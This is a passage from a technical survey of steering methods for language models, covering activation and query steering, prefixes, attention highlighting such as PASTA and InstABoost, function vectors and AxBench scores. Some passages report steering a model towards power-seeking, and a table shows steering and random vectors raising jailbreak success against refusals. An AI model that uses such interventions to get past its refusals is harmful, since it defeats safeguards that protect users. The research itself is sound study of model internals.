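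We can interpret some of these transformed vectors by looking at which tokens they promote. Cheng and colleagues did this for a Gemma refusal vector trained by gradient descent, multiplying W_OV v by the unembedding for individual heads. The original vector's top tokens had nothing to do with refusal, but one head in layer 16 turned it into a direction that promoted "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety". A head in layer 17 suppressed tokens related to harm, so some heads partly counteract the steering.

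The freezing test does not rule out a role for attention. The saved attention weights came from the unsteered model reading text that the steered model had already written. If a reply begins with an apology, the unsteered model's attention will probably reflect that apology too. The test therefore removes the vector's influence on attention within each step, but not the influence that reaches attention through the text. The study also covers only one concept, refusal, at one layer per model. Refusal may be an unusually easy case, since refusals read much the same whatever the request.

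*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) provides some support from a different kind of behaviour. It examines vectors trained with reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, feeding the penultimate layer's vector into any single query or key projection had little effect. More than half of the vector's benefit remained when it bypassed the attention layer, and feeding it into one particular value projection made up the rest. However, a vector added so close to the output has almost no later heads to influence, so this is weaker evidence about steering in the middle of a network.

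### Steering the queries

Attention weights matter much more when the researcher adds the vector to the queries. Torop and colleagues introduced this method, and Luo and colleagues studied its side effects. Each head gets its own vector r, usually a difference of means computed from its queries:

qᵢ ← qᵢ + αr

This adds α r·kⱼ/√d to the score of source token j. The ratio between the attention weights of any two tokens j and m is therefore multiplied by

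exp(α r · (kⱼ − kₘ) / √d)

Attention shifts towards tokens whose keys point along r. The values stay the same and the head adds no constant, so the vector can change that head's output only by shifting its attention.

Torop and colleagues chose to steer queries and values because these separated examples with a concept from examples without it more often than head outputs did. Steering the queries, the values or both gave the best result in 13 of 16 experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. This shows that changing where heads attend can be part of an effective steering method, although the 13 include cases where steering the values produced some or all of the effect.

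Luo and colleagues found that query steering damages other abilities and attributed the damage to the same movement of attention. They call the smallest set of tokens that receives 80 per cent of a head's attention its focus tokens, and the rest its tail tokens. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 were focus tokens. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B towards seeking power at a strength of 4, the focus tokens lost at least 10 percentage points of attention in 31 per cent of cases, counting each head at each generated token as one case.

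In one example, a school maths problem, Ashley's pizza delivery costs $15 and she wants to tip a fifth of that. The unsteered model correctly answers $18. The steered model replies that it can't solve the problem "since the cost of the pizza is not provided". At a steering strength of 5, 11 of 100 replies falsely claimed that information was missing, compared with none before steering, and accuracy fell from 75 to 53 per cent. We would expect these errors if attention had moved away from the numbers in the question, and a general loss of fluency would not easily explain them.

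### Protecting the focus tokens

Removing every part of r that changes the attention weights would remedy this, but it would also remove the steering. Luo and colleagues tried an approximate version by projecting out the directions along which keys vary most. Removing directions that accounted for only 20 per cent of the variation eliminated most of the effect on truthfulness.

Their method, SKOP (Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections), only tries to stop attention from moving between focus tokens and tail tokens. It collects the differences k_a − k_b between the keys of focus tokens a and tail tokens b, and finds the main directions of these differences. With those directions as the columns of a matrix U, the new vector is

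r′ = r − UUᵀr

This is the projection that researchers use to remove a concept from an activation, applied here to the steering vector itself.

For example, suppose the focus tokens have the keys (2,1) and (2,2), and the tail tokens have (0,1) and (0,2). The two groups differ mainly along the first coordinate. With α/√d = 1, steering with r = (−1,3) adds 1 and 4 to the focus tokens' scores and 3 and 6 to the tail tokens', so attention shifts towards the tail. Projecting the first coordinate out of r leaves r′ = (0,3), which adds 3 and 6 in both groups. Steering then no longer favours the tail, but it still shifts attention within each group.

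SKOP removes enough directions to cover 90 per cent of the squared size of the differences. It does this only in the 20 per cent of heads where r would disturb the balance most, and steers the other heads as before. To find the directions, Luo and colleagues ran the unsteered model on 4,000 texts, including maths problems, instructions and stories.

The table shows the main results for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o scored power-seeking from 1 to 4, and the other scores run from 0 to 100:

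| Test | Unsteered | Query steering | With SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Power-seeking | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 75.2 | 22.5 | 66.6 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 66.3 | 34.2 | 65.0 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 70.5 | 38.3 | 65.2 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 26.2 | 11.5 | 25.0 |

Steering lowered Llama's average score on the four ability tests by 33 points without the projection and by 4 points with it. For Gemma, the drops were 32 and 7 points, respectively. The calibration texts included problems from GSM8K, which probably improved the results on that test. But when calibration used only reading comprehension texts, Llama still averaged 42.7, compared with 26.6 for ordinary query steering and 59.6 for no steering.

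The comparison makes ordinary query steering look more damaging than it has to be, because Luo and colleagues measured abilities at the strength that gave the highest steering score. A careful user would accept less steering in return for less damage. But they also tested a range of strengths, and SKOP preserved abilities better throughout.

The direction of the part SKOP removes matters, so its benefit doesn't come only from making the vector shorter. One test shortened the original vectors in the high-risk heads to the same length as the projected ones. Steering scores were nearly equal (64.5 for the shortened vectors and 64.1 for SKOP), but average accuracy on maths and common sense was 36.4 with the shortened vectors and 62.6 with SKOP.

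They also steered only the high-risk heads, using each part of r separately. The part that SKOP keeps produced 88 per cent of the full vector's gain in truthfulness and 21 per cent of its damage, while the part that SKOP removes produced 20 per cent of the gain and 63 per cent of the damage. When they scaled up the removed part to the same length as the kept part, truthfulness increased but accuracy collapsed. Moving attention away from the focus tokens can apparently steer the model too, but with much more damage.

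The difference was clearer on long texts. Luo and colleagues steered Llama to put its answers in quotation marks while it searched for a fact in a text of 16,000 tokens. The model found the fact 97.8 per cent of the time without steering, 88.2 per cent with SKOP and 72.6 per cent with query steering. SKOP also produced the quotation marks more often, in 71.6 per cent of answers compared with 36.4 per cent. The test covered only one formatting task on one model.

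Luo and colleagues suspect that the remaining steering effect comes mainly from attention moving among the focus tokens. That would fit the method, but they haven't ruled out attention moving among the tail tokens or shifting between the groups in ways the projection misses.

### Steering where a model listens

A vector can change attention without being added directly to the queries. In *Steering Where to Listen*, Lin and Lee (2026) steered the residual stream of Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, two models that take both sound and text as input. They gave each model the same recording with two different instructions, one to focus on the meaningful part of the audio and one to focus on all of it, and took the difference between the resulting activations at the last token. For each generated token, they added a tenth of this difference at every layer and rescaled the result to the activation's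 original length.

In Qwen2-Audio, this increased the share of attention on the audio, mainly in the later layers. A focus instruction in the prompt left that share almost unchanged, as did steering at the same strength with a vector that contrasted activations with and without the audio.

Lin and Lee then tested whether the shift in attention could be used to locate a sound. They built 500 recordings, each with three sounds of about five seconds, such as a dog, a frog and someone speaking French. To find a cat, for example, they made a vector from a question about which part of the recording contained the cat and a general instruction to analyse everything. They compared the model's attention with and without this vector, giving later layers more weight, and chose the five-second stretch whose share of attention had grown most.

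On average, the chosen stretch covered 60.87% of the correct sound in Qwen2-Audio and 68.72% in Audio Flamingo 3. Random guessing would cover 27.74%. Asking the models directly for the start time gave 31.84% and 46.75%, largely because they tended to choose early times regardless of when the sound occurred.

The averages include some weak results. For sounds at the beginning of a recording, the method did no better in Qwen2-Audio than asking directly (both about 37 per cent). For sounds in the middle, it reached only 48 per cent in Audio Flamingo 3, where random guessing would get 42. Still, the overall result is too far above chance to be an accident, so this vector does move attention to particular places. Lin and Lee didn't test whether the models' answers depend on that movement, which would require freezing the attention weights as Cheng and colleagues did.

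### Why the results differ

The three studies differ in several ways:

| | Cheng and colleagues | Luo and colleagues | Lin and Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the vector goes | Residual stream, one layer | Queries of every head, every layer | Residual stream, every layer |
| Source of the vector | Harmful and harmless requests | Examples with and without a behaviour | Instructions about what to listen to |
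| What they measured | Refusal with frozen attention weights | Target behaviour and other abilities | Attention to the audio |

None of them varied these differences one at a time, so any explanation of the contrast is an inference.

Where the vector is added probably explains most of the difference between refusal steering and query steering. A vector added to the queries has to change attention to have any effect. A vector added to the residual stream can also act through the values, the MLPs and the unembedding, and these routes seem to be enough for refusal steering. The number of layers affected may also matter, since Luo and colleagues changed the queries throughout the network, while Cheng and colleagues left every layer before the steering point unchanged.

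This can't explain the audio result, because Lin and Lee also steered the residual stream. Here the content of the vector seems more important. Their own comparison supports this, since they added two vectors to the same model at the same strength, and only the one made from contrasting instructions noticeably changed attention. We should also expect refusal to differ from the audio task, because a refusal needs little information from the prompt beyond the fact that the model should refuse, and a constant vector can supply that. The same vector can't contain the position of a cat's miaow in a recording the model hasn't heard yet. To find it, the model has to compare something with the tokens of that recording, which attention heads do by matching queries against keys.

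The choice of measurement could also hide a similarity. Cheng and colleagues showed that refusal steering works without changes to the attention weights, but they didn't test whether those changes harm other abilities. When Luo and colleagues applied Contrastive Activation Addition to the residual stream at every layer, Llama's score on the GSM8K maths test fell from 75.2 to 14.0. They couldn't isolate the cause, because the vector changes queries, keys, values and MLP inputs together. Changes to the attention weights may contribute little to the intended effect of residual-stream steering and still cause some of its damage. Repeating the maths test with the attention weights frozen would show how much of the damage those changes cause.

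## How steering differs from attention, prompts and learned prefixes

Attention and steering both add to the residual stream. Attention is a trained part of the network, and what it adds is a mixture of information from the tokens the model is reading, computed anew for every input. A steering vector is added from outside the network, stays the same for every input, and usually comes from examples that a researcher collected beforehand.

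An attention head can copy the sender's name from an email the user has just pasted in. A fixed steering vector can't contain that name, although it may help attention heads find it, as Lin and Lee's vectors did with sounds.

Prompts, prefixes and attention steering also change a model's behaviour without changing its parameters. A prefix is a set of learned keys and values placed before the input, and every later token can attend to them. Attention steering changes the attention weights directly so that chosen parts of the input have more influence.

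| | What changes | Who sets it | Does it depend on the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | Activations, usually in the residual stream | A researcher, in advance | No |
| Attention | Nothing from outside; it is part of the normal computation | Training sets the matrices, and the model computes the attention weights | Yes |
| Attention steering | The attention weights | The user marks the text, and a researcher sets the strength | Yes, because it rescales weights computed for that input |
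| Prompt | The input text | The user or developer | The wording is fixed, but how much attention it gets varies |
| Prefix | Extra keys and values in every layer | Gradient descent on examples of a task | The keys and values are fixed, but how much attention they get varies |

### A prefix as steering with a variable strength

Li and Liang introduced learned prefixes in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021). They froze a language model's weights and trained only the prefix, a set of extra keys and values, for tasks such as summarising articles. Attention heads use these in the same way as the keys and values of earlier tokens, although they don't correspond to any text.

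To see what a prefix does, take one head and one query q. Add up exp(q·kⱼ/√d) over the ordinary tokens and call the total Z_C, then do the same over the prefix and call that total Z_P. With the prefix in place, the head computes

output = (Σ_C exp(q·kⱼ/√d) vⱼ + Σ_P exp(q·kⱼ/√d) vⱼ) / (Z_C + Z_P)

where vⱼ is the value vector at position j. The sum over ordinary tokens is Z_C times the output the head would have given without a prefix. The sum over the prefix is Z_P times the output it would have given if it had seen only the prefix. Therefore

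output = (1 − λ)·(normal output) + λ·(prefix output), with λ = Z_P / (Z_C + Z_P)

The number λ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix, and it depends on the query. For example, suppose there are three ordinary tokens, each with a score of 0, and one prefix token. A query that gives the prefix token a score of −0.29 produces λ = 0.2, and one that gives it a score of 1.5 produces λ = 0.6. If the normal output is (1,0) and the prefix output is (0,1), we get:

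| λ | Output with the prefix | Output after adding λ·(0,1) as a steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.8, 0.2) | (1, 0.2) |
| 0.6 | (0.4, 0.6) | (1, 0.6) |

A prefix thus acts like a steering vector whose strength depends on the input, but it also shrinks the head's normal output. A steering vector added to the residual stream shrinks the original content too, but only when the next layer normalises its input. With a single prefix token, the added direction is always that token's value vector, but with several, the direction can also vary because the query affects how the head mixes their values.

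The identity predates most work on steering. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) credits it to a 2021 paper by He and colleagues. *Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (Jiang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) uses it to redesign the prefix as a separate module that runs in parallel with the frozen attention layer and adds its output to that layer's output.

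The formula for λ also shows that a prefix weakens as the text gets longer. If all attention scores are equal, a prefix of 32 tokens gets 24 per cent of the attention in a text of 100 tokens, but only 0.3 per cent in a text of 10,000. A steering vector added at every position doesn't fade in this way.

### Written prompts and soft prompts

The derivation applies whether or not the prefix was trained. An instruction at the start of a prompt also supplies keys and values in every layer, and these stay the same whatever the user types next, because tokens can't attend to later ones. We can therefore treat the instruction as a prefix whose keys and values come from words.

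Soft prompts fall between ordinary prompts and learned prefixes. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) trains a sequence of vectors that goes in front of the token embeddings. The vectors needn't match any word, but the frozen model still computes their keys and values in the usual way. Li, Yang and colleagues prove that every soft prompt at the start of the input has an equivalent prefix in models that process text from left to right. Running the model on the soft prompt and storing the keys and values from each layer produces that prefix. In a small three-layer model, the two versions agreed up to rounding error, as long as the text kept the same position numbers in both.

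Prefixes are more flexible because gradient descent can set the keys and values of each layer separately. *Prefix-Tuning* reports a significant drop in performance when only the embeddings are trainable. It ranks full prefixes as the most expressive, followed by trained embeddings and then written prompts. Adding prefix tokens improved performance up to about 200 tokens for summaries and 10 for turning tables into text, after which performance fell slightly.

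*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats a trained model as a Bayesian predictor over the tasks in its training data, and a prompt as evidence about the current task. On this view, some target tasks cannot be achieved with any prompt and require changes to the weights.

In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) prove that there is a transformer that can approximate any reasonably smooth function from sequences to sequences if it gets the right prompt. But for a given single layer with frozen weights, they construct datasets that no prompt of any length can make it memorise. The first result guarantees only that such a transformer exists, so it doesn't establish what prompts can do for an existing model.

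### Can a prefix redirect attention?

Petrov, Torr and Bibi argued in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023) that, within one layer, a prefix multiplies every ordinary token's attention weight by the same factor. If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a prefix that halves them leaves 0.35 and 0.15. The first token still gets 7/3 times as much attention as the second, and no prefix can change that ratio. Fine-tuning can change it by altering the matrices that compute queries and keys.

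A steering vector added to the residual stream can raise one token's attention weight relative to another's, because it changes the query.

However, the restriction holds only for a given set of queries and keys. A prefix in layer 1 changes that layer's output, so the heads in layer 2 receive different inputs and compute different queries and keys. The ratios therefore have to match those of the original model only in the lowest layer with a prefix. According to Li, Yang and colleagues, Petrov and colleagues themselves recognised that the restriction depends on the queries and keys. Petrov's group proved in 2024 that prefix-tuning a pretrained transformer can approximate any function in a broad class.

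Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, tested the idea on modern language models. They found that prefixes changed attention patterns significantly, and longer prefixes changed them more, but the models still performed badly. They conclude that an inability to change attention patterns can't be what limits prefixes in deep networks.

This doesn't contradict the one-layer result. A large measured change can combine two effects. The prefix takes a share of attention in every layer, and the lower layers alter the queries and keys of the higher ones. Only the second effect can redirect attention among the user's own words. Wang, Chen and colleagues explain the greater change from longer prefixes by a larger λ, which by itself doesn't change the ratios of attention among those words. But the experiments are evidence against using a theorem about one layer to explain how a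 32-layer model performs.

Their own explanation is the trade-off in the formula. A long prefix crowds out the input, while a short one has little influence on a long text. To avoid this, they took the prefix out of the softmax and replaced it with a trained matrix M:

output = normal output + φ(q)ᵀM

Here φ is a simple fixed function of the query. The normal output keeps its full size, and the added part no longer competes with the text for attention. If φ gave the same result for every query, this would be ordinary steering of a head's output with a constant vector. LLaMA-Adapter, a method from 2023, is another intermediate case:

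| Method | What the head computes |
|---|---|
| Prefix | (1 − λ)·normal output + λ·prefix output |
| LLaMA-Adapter | normal output + g·prefix output, where g is a trained number |
| PrefixMemory-Tuning | normal output + φ(q)ᵀM |
| Steering vector on the head's output | normal output + αv |

Wang, Chen and colleagues compared their method with ordinary prefixes and with LoRA on three classification tasks. They trained on only one example per class and averaged the accuracy over five runs:

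| Model and task | Prefix | LoRA | PrefixMemory-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, emotions | 5.6% | 36.2% | 45.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, encyclopedia topics | 61.3% | 90.1% | 92.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, BigBench | 21.3% | 67.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, emotions | 21.2% | 26.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, encyclopedia topics | 82.0% | 89.5% | 96.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, BigBench | 52.0% | 61.4% | 76.6% |

The gains over ordinary prefixes are large, but they don't prove that the trade-off was the problem. The new method also replaces the prefix's keys and values with a more flexible matrix, which could account for much of the improvement. Testing the explanation would require moving an otherwise unchanged prefix out of the softmax.

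### Whether a prefix can be stored in the weights

A steering vector that applies at every position can be merged into the network as a permanent bias. The *Categorical Atlas*, an October 2026 technical report that classifies 382 fine-tuning methods, examines whether a prefix can be merged in a similar way. Li, Yang and colleagues wrote it with Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic language model. They also had language models referee the proofs, which led to corrections in 27 of the report's 41 numbered results, including the one on prefixes. The main argument about merging is short enough to check by hand.

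Consider an input with only one token, x. A head without a prefix has nowhere else to look, so the attention weight is 1 and the output is just W_O W_V x. Whatever numbers we put in the head's matrices, the output is a linear function of x (or an affine one, if the head has biases). With a prefix, the output is

(1 − λ(x))·W_O W_V x + λ(x)·(prefix output)

Since λ changes with x, this is generally not affine, so no choice of weights for the head can reproduce it.

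In an attention head where everything is a single number and all the matrices equal 1, adding one prefix token with key 1 and value 0 gives outputs of 0, 0.5 and 1.76 for x = 0, 1 and 2. These outputs are not an affine function of x, because an affine function that gives 0 and 0.5 for the first two inputs would give 1 for the third.

Li, Yang and colleagues prove that one generally can't merge a prefix into the weights of a standard attention head. One exception is a head whose output matrix is zero. Some architectures also give each head an extra trainable key and value, which could hold a one-token prefix.

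The proof covers one head at a time, so it does not rule out that changes elsewhere in the network, such as in the MLP layers, could reproduce the prefix's effect on the final output. Calling prefixes "unmergeable" without that qualification would overstate the result.

### Turning up attention to chosen words

The formula for λ also applies to any part of an ordinary prompt. If we split the visible tokens into an instruction and everything else, λ is the share of attention that the instruction receives. Attention steering changes this share directly.

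Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced a method called PASTA (Post-hoc Attention Steering Approach). The user highlights part of the prompt, and in selected heads PASTA multiplies the attention weights of all other tokens by a small factor β, then rescales the weights to sum to one:

a′ᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ / C for highlighted tokens

a′ᵢⱼ = βaᵢⱼ / C for all other tokens

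where C is whatever total makes the new weights sum to one. Zhang and colleagues used β = 0.01. For example, suppose a head gives "hate", "you" and "because" weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and we highlight "because". Its weight rises to 0.91, while the others fall to 0.07 and 0.02. The ratio between "hate" and "you" stays the same, as it would with a prefix, but unlike a prefix, PASTA can change the order of real words in the prompt.

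Steering selected heads worked better than steering all of them. Zhang and colleagues chose the heads by steering each one separately on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks and keeping those that ranked near the top on every task. LLaMA-7B did best with 50 to 100 steered heads.

The tests of PASTA covered four kinds of task: answering in JSON format, changing "he" and "she" to "they", finding someone's occupation in a biography, and accepting a new fact that contradicts an old one. LLaMA-7B averaged 67.3 per cent with a plain prompt, 73.5 with three worked examples in the prompt, and 95.5 with PASTA. PASTA averaged 85.9 when its attention heads were chosen without using the task being tested. Putting asterisks around the important text in a plain prompt lowered the average to 49.4.

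When PASTA highlighted the formatting instruction in prompts to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the share of answers that were valid JSON rose from 29 to 92 per cent. But the share that also gave the right occupation fell from 25 to 19 per cent. The occupation was in the biography, which wasn't highlighted, so the model may have attended too much to the instruction and too little to the biography.

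In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) showed that PASTA and a later method, SpotLight, can both be written as adding a constant to some of the attention scores before the softmax. PASTA adds log β, a negative number, to the scores outside the instruction. SpotLight first measures the instruction's share of attention and boosts it only if it falls below a target. Guardieiro and colleagues propose a simpler rule, InstABoost, which adds the same constant B to the instruction's scores in every head and layer, multiplying the instruction's unnormalised weights by M = exp(B).

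The differences become clear if we calculate the instruction's new share of attention in three heads:

| Share before | PASTA, β = 0.01 | SpotLight, target 0.3 | InstABoost, M = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.77 |

(The SpotLight values fall short of the target because the softmax rescales the weights after the boost.)

SpotLight makes the largest relative change in attention heads that normally give the instruction little weight, and the model may need some of those heads to process the user's question. InstABoost barely affects them, so choosing which heads to steer is less important.

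Guardieiro and colleagues compared the methods on 15 tasks with Llama 3 8B. The table gives success rates in per cent. For activation steering, it shows the best of five methods for each type of task:

| Type of task | Instruction only | Activation steering | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 86.0 | 58.5 | 88.5 | 79.0 | 92.5 |
| Emotion | 69.3 | 52.7 | 82.3 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
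| Jailbreak | 0.0 | 66.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 59.4 |
| Question answering | 62.5 | 59.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 62.5 |
| Toxicity | 64.0 | 48.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |

Attention steering always uses a written instruction, so the fairest baseline is the same instruction without any boost. Against that baseline, InstABoost helped a lot with emotions and jailbreaks, a little with personas, and not at all with questions or toxicity. Activation steering did slightly better on jailbreaks, where the aim is to get the model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Adding a random vector did better still, at 82.5 per cent, so any sufficiently large disturbance may improve results on these tasks.

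The methods also failed in different ways. Strong steering vectors made the text repetitive and incoherent. SpotLight kept the text fluent but made it irrelevant. When asked to define art in a sad tone, the model talked about its sadness and ignored art. InstABoost lost only a little fluency and relevance as its strength increased.

### Editing the keys instead

PASTA needs the full table of attention weights, with one entry for every pair of tokens. FlashAttention, a widely used way of computing attention, saves memory by never storing this table. In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the proposed method, SEKA, avoids the problem by editing the keys of the highlighted tokens before the model computes attention. In its simplest form,

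k′ = k + gPk

where g is a strength and P projects the key onto directions associated with relevance. To find these directions, Li, Niu and colleagues compare the keys of the same text when it accompanies a relevant question and when it accompanies an irrelevant one. The edit adds g q·(Pk)/√d to a highlighted token's score. This can shift attention because SEKA changes only some keys, and by different amounts.

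On prompts averaging 4,362 tokens, Qwen3-8B took 0.55 seconds without steering, 0.58 with SEKA and 1.58 with PASTA. In batches of ten, PASTA also increased peak memory from 28 to 51 gigabytes, while SEKA left it almost unchanged.

SEKA also generally worked better. On the task with conflicting facts, Qwen3-8B preferred the new fact 39 per cent of the time without steering, 93 per cent with PASTA and 99 per cent with SEKA. Random projections applied to the same heads reached 96 per cent, so the learned directions contributed little on that task in this model. They mattered much more in Gemma 3 12B, where random projections reached 63 per cent and SEKA reached 99 per cent.

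In another test, the answer to a question appeared in one of 30 passages. Models tend to miss answers in the middle of such a text. Highlighting the middle passages with SEKA reversed this pattern, while PASTA generally did worse than no steering. When Li, Niu and colleagues highlighted all the passages, models still tended to miss answers in the middle, and the problem sometimes got slightly worse. Highlighting everything gives no passage a clear advantage, so the user has to know roughly where the important text is.

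Li, Niu and colleagues describe activation steering as changing what a model knows, and attention steering as changing where it looks. The distinction helps in choosing a method, but the audio experiments show that activation steering can also change what a model attends to.

### Vectors that attention heads write themselves

Attention heads sometimes produce vectors very similar to steering vectors on their own. Given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:", a capable language model will probably continue with "slow", without being told to give opposites. Picking up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning.

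Hendel, Geva and Globerson ran models on a few examples of a task followed by a dummy word, and recorded the activation at the last token in an intermediate layer (*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, 2023). They called this activation a task vector. They then ran each model on a new word without examples, and replaced its activation at the corresponding position with the task vector. The models performed the task with most of the accuracy they had when given the examples. The task vector couldn't simply have contained the answer, because it was recorded with a different word.

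In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd and colleagues traced a similar vector to particular attention heads. For each head, they averaged its output at the last token over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the task, and put back one head's average output at a time. Most heads made little difference, but a small number clearly raised the probability of the right answer. The sum of those heads' average outputs is the function vector:

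v = Σ (average output of each selected head)

Adding v to the residual stream at the last token made the model perform the task without any examples. This is ordinary steering with α = 1, except that Todd and colleagues removed irrelevant content by averaging over prompts and selecting attention heads by their causal effect, instead of subtracting activations for contrasting examples.

The prefix formula helps explain how heads can write such a vector. The examples in the prompt act as the prefix, so each head adds λ times a mixture of what it copies from them. Wang, Chen and colleagues draw on related work by Chen and colleagues (2024), who approximate this contribution by replacing the exponential in attention with a product of two simpler functions. This combines all the examples into one matrix, which the model could compute once and reuse for every query. The contribution still depends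 on the query, but prompts in the same format end with similar tokens, such as a colon, which may be why a single average vector works for so many of them.

Function vectors also show that the same vector can have different effects on different prompts. A vector for opposites makes the model output "slow" after "fast" and "small" after "big". The vector, which contains neither answer, causes later layers to find the opposite of whichever word is in the prompt. Those layers must already be able to do this.

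## How well steering works and how it fails

Most of the success rates so far come from papers that introduced the method they were testing. Each team chose its own concepts, models and measure of success, so we can't compare the figures directly. In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues published AxBench, a benchmark that tests very different methods on the same task. The model has to follow an ordinary instruction while working an unrelated concept, such as apple trees, into its answer.

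### AxBench

The concepts come from the labels of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2, with 500 for each of four layers, two in the 2-billion-parameter model and two in the 9-billion-parameter model. For each concept, the methods that need examples get 144 answers written by an OpenAI language model, half with the concept and half without. Wu, Arora and colleagues prompted that model to relate its answer to the concept even if the result wasn't fully coherent, so a method can learn from these examples to insert the concept, but not how to do it gracefully.

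For the test, the steered model answers ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a public collection. Five serve to choose the steering strength and the other five give the result. A language model acts as judge and awards 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, but one with 2, 2 and 0 points scores 0. A fluent answer about apple trees therefore scores 0 if it ignores the question.

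The prompting baseline puts an instruction to include the concept, written by another language model, before the user's request. The other methods include LoReFT and ReFT-r1. LoReFT is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains small edits to the activations of prompt tokens at several layers. ReFT-r1 trains a single direction for each concept.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
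|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |

(For prompting, the layer only determines which list of concepts the model had to include.)

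Prompting and LoReFT scored equally well in the small model, but prompting scored much higher in the larger one. The difference of means, the most common method in the literature, scored about a quarter as high as prompting, but it was among the best methods in AxBench's separate test of detecting concepts in text. Evidently, difference-of-means vectors, like autoencoder features, can be good at detecting a concept but poor at producing it.

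Jørgensen and Hansen object that the comparison can seem unfair, because Gemma's developers trained it to follow written instructions. That is true, but most people who might use steering also have a model trained this way. The choice of task is a more important limit. Making a model mention apple trees in an unrelated answer is an odd goal, and a method that does it badly may still be good at changing refusal or sycophancy.

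Sparse autoencoders scored low on the benchmark partly because the wrong features were used. These were chosen by what activates them rather than by their effect on the output. When Arad and colleagues selected features by output score, the result in the 9B model at layer 20 rose from 0.191 to 0.546. Jørgensen and Hansen, who call their paper a partial rebuttal of AxBench, used their own labels and tuned the strength of each feature separately. They came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA fine-tuning but stayed below prompting. They also kept only the 50 best matches, which made their list of concepts easier than one chosen by someone else.

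### Better training, and the ranking in 2026

The way a vector is trained greatly affects how well it steers. In AxBench, a vector trained by gradient descent with the steering strength fixed at 1 scored only 0.072 in the 2B model and 0.024 in the 9B model. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of vector on the same kind of objective but varied the strength at random during training, and it scored 0.663 and 0.788.

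They then replaced the objective with one based on preferences, which they call RePS (Reference-free Preference Steering). Training increases

(β/|y⁺|) log p(y⁺) − (1/|y⁻|) log p(y⁻)

where y⁺ and y⁻ are answers with and without the concept, p is the steered model's probability and |y| is the length of the answer. The factor β is at least 1 and grows when the unsteered model finds y⁺ unlikely. Training also runs the other way round. It projects the vector's direction out of the activations and rewards the model for preferring y⁻, so that the same vector can later suppress the concept.

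Cao and colleagues' earlier preference method, BiPO, scored poorly in the same test, at about 0.2. It compares the steered model with the unsteered one at every step, which tends to keep the two similar. Wu, Yu and colleagues suspect this is why it fails when the desired answer is very unlikely, such as a reply about programming that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, made two further changes. They train the steering strength α together with the vector v, so nobody has to search for a strength afterwards. A training step changes the product αv by

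Δα·v + α·Δv + Δα·Δv

and they require that none of these three terms vanish or explode as the width n of the model grows. It follows that the learning rates for α and v should be inversely proportional to each other. In practice they start v with entries of about 1/√n and α at a multiple of √n. For n = 2,500 and a multiple of 1, that means entries of about 0.02 and a strength of 50. The initial values and learning rates still need tuning, but only once for each layer of a model.

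Their other change is to steer only four tokens, the first two and the last two of the prompt. In their trials on ten concepts, steering the whole prompt made the answers express the concept most strongly but gave the lowest overall scores, because the answers got worse in other ways.

Putting the results together gives this ranking for single vectors:

| Model | Prompting | Vector trained to predict example answers | RePS | Preference-trained, four tokens |
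|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.663 | 0.756 | 0.803 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.788 | 0.892 | 0.905 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.486 | 1.219 | 1.230 | |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.547 | 1.228 | 1.269 | |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.060 | 0.798 | 0.947 | 1.102 |

Only comparisons within a row are reliable, because the last three rows use 100 concepts instead of 500 and the Gemma 3 models wrote much longer answers.

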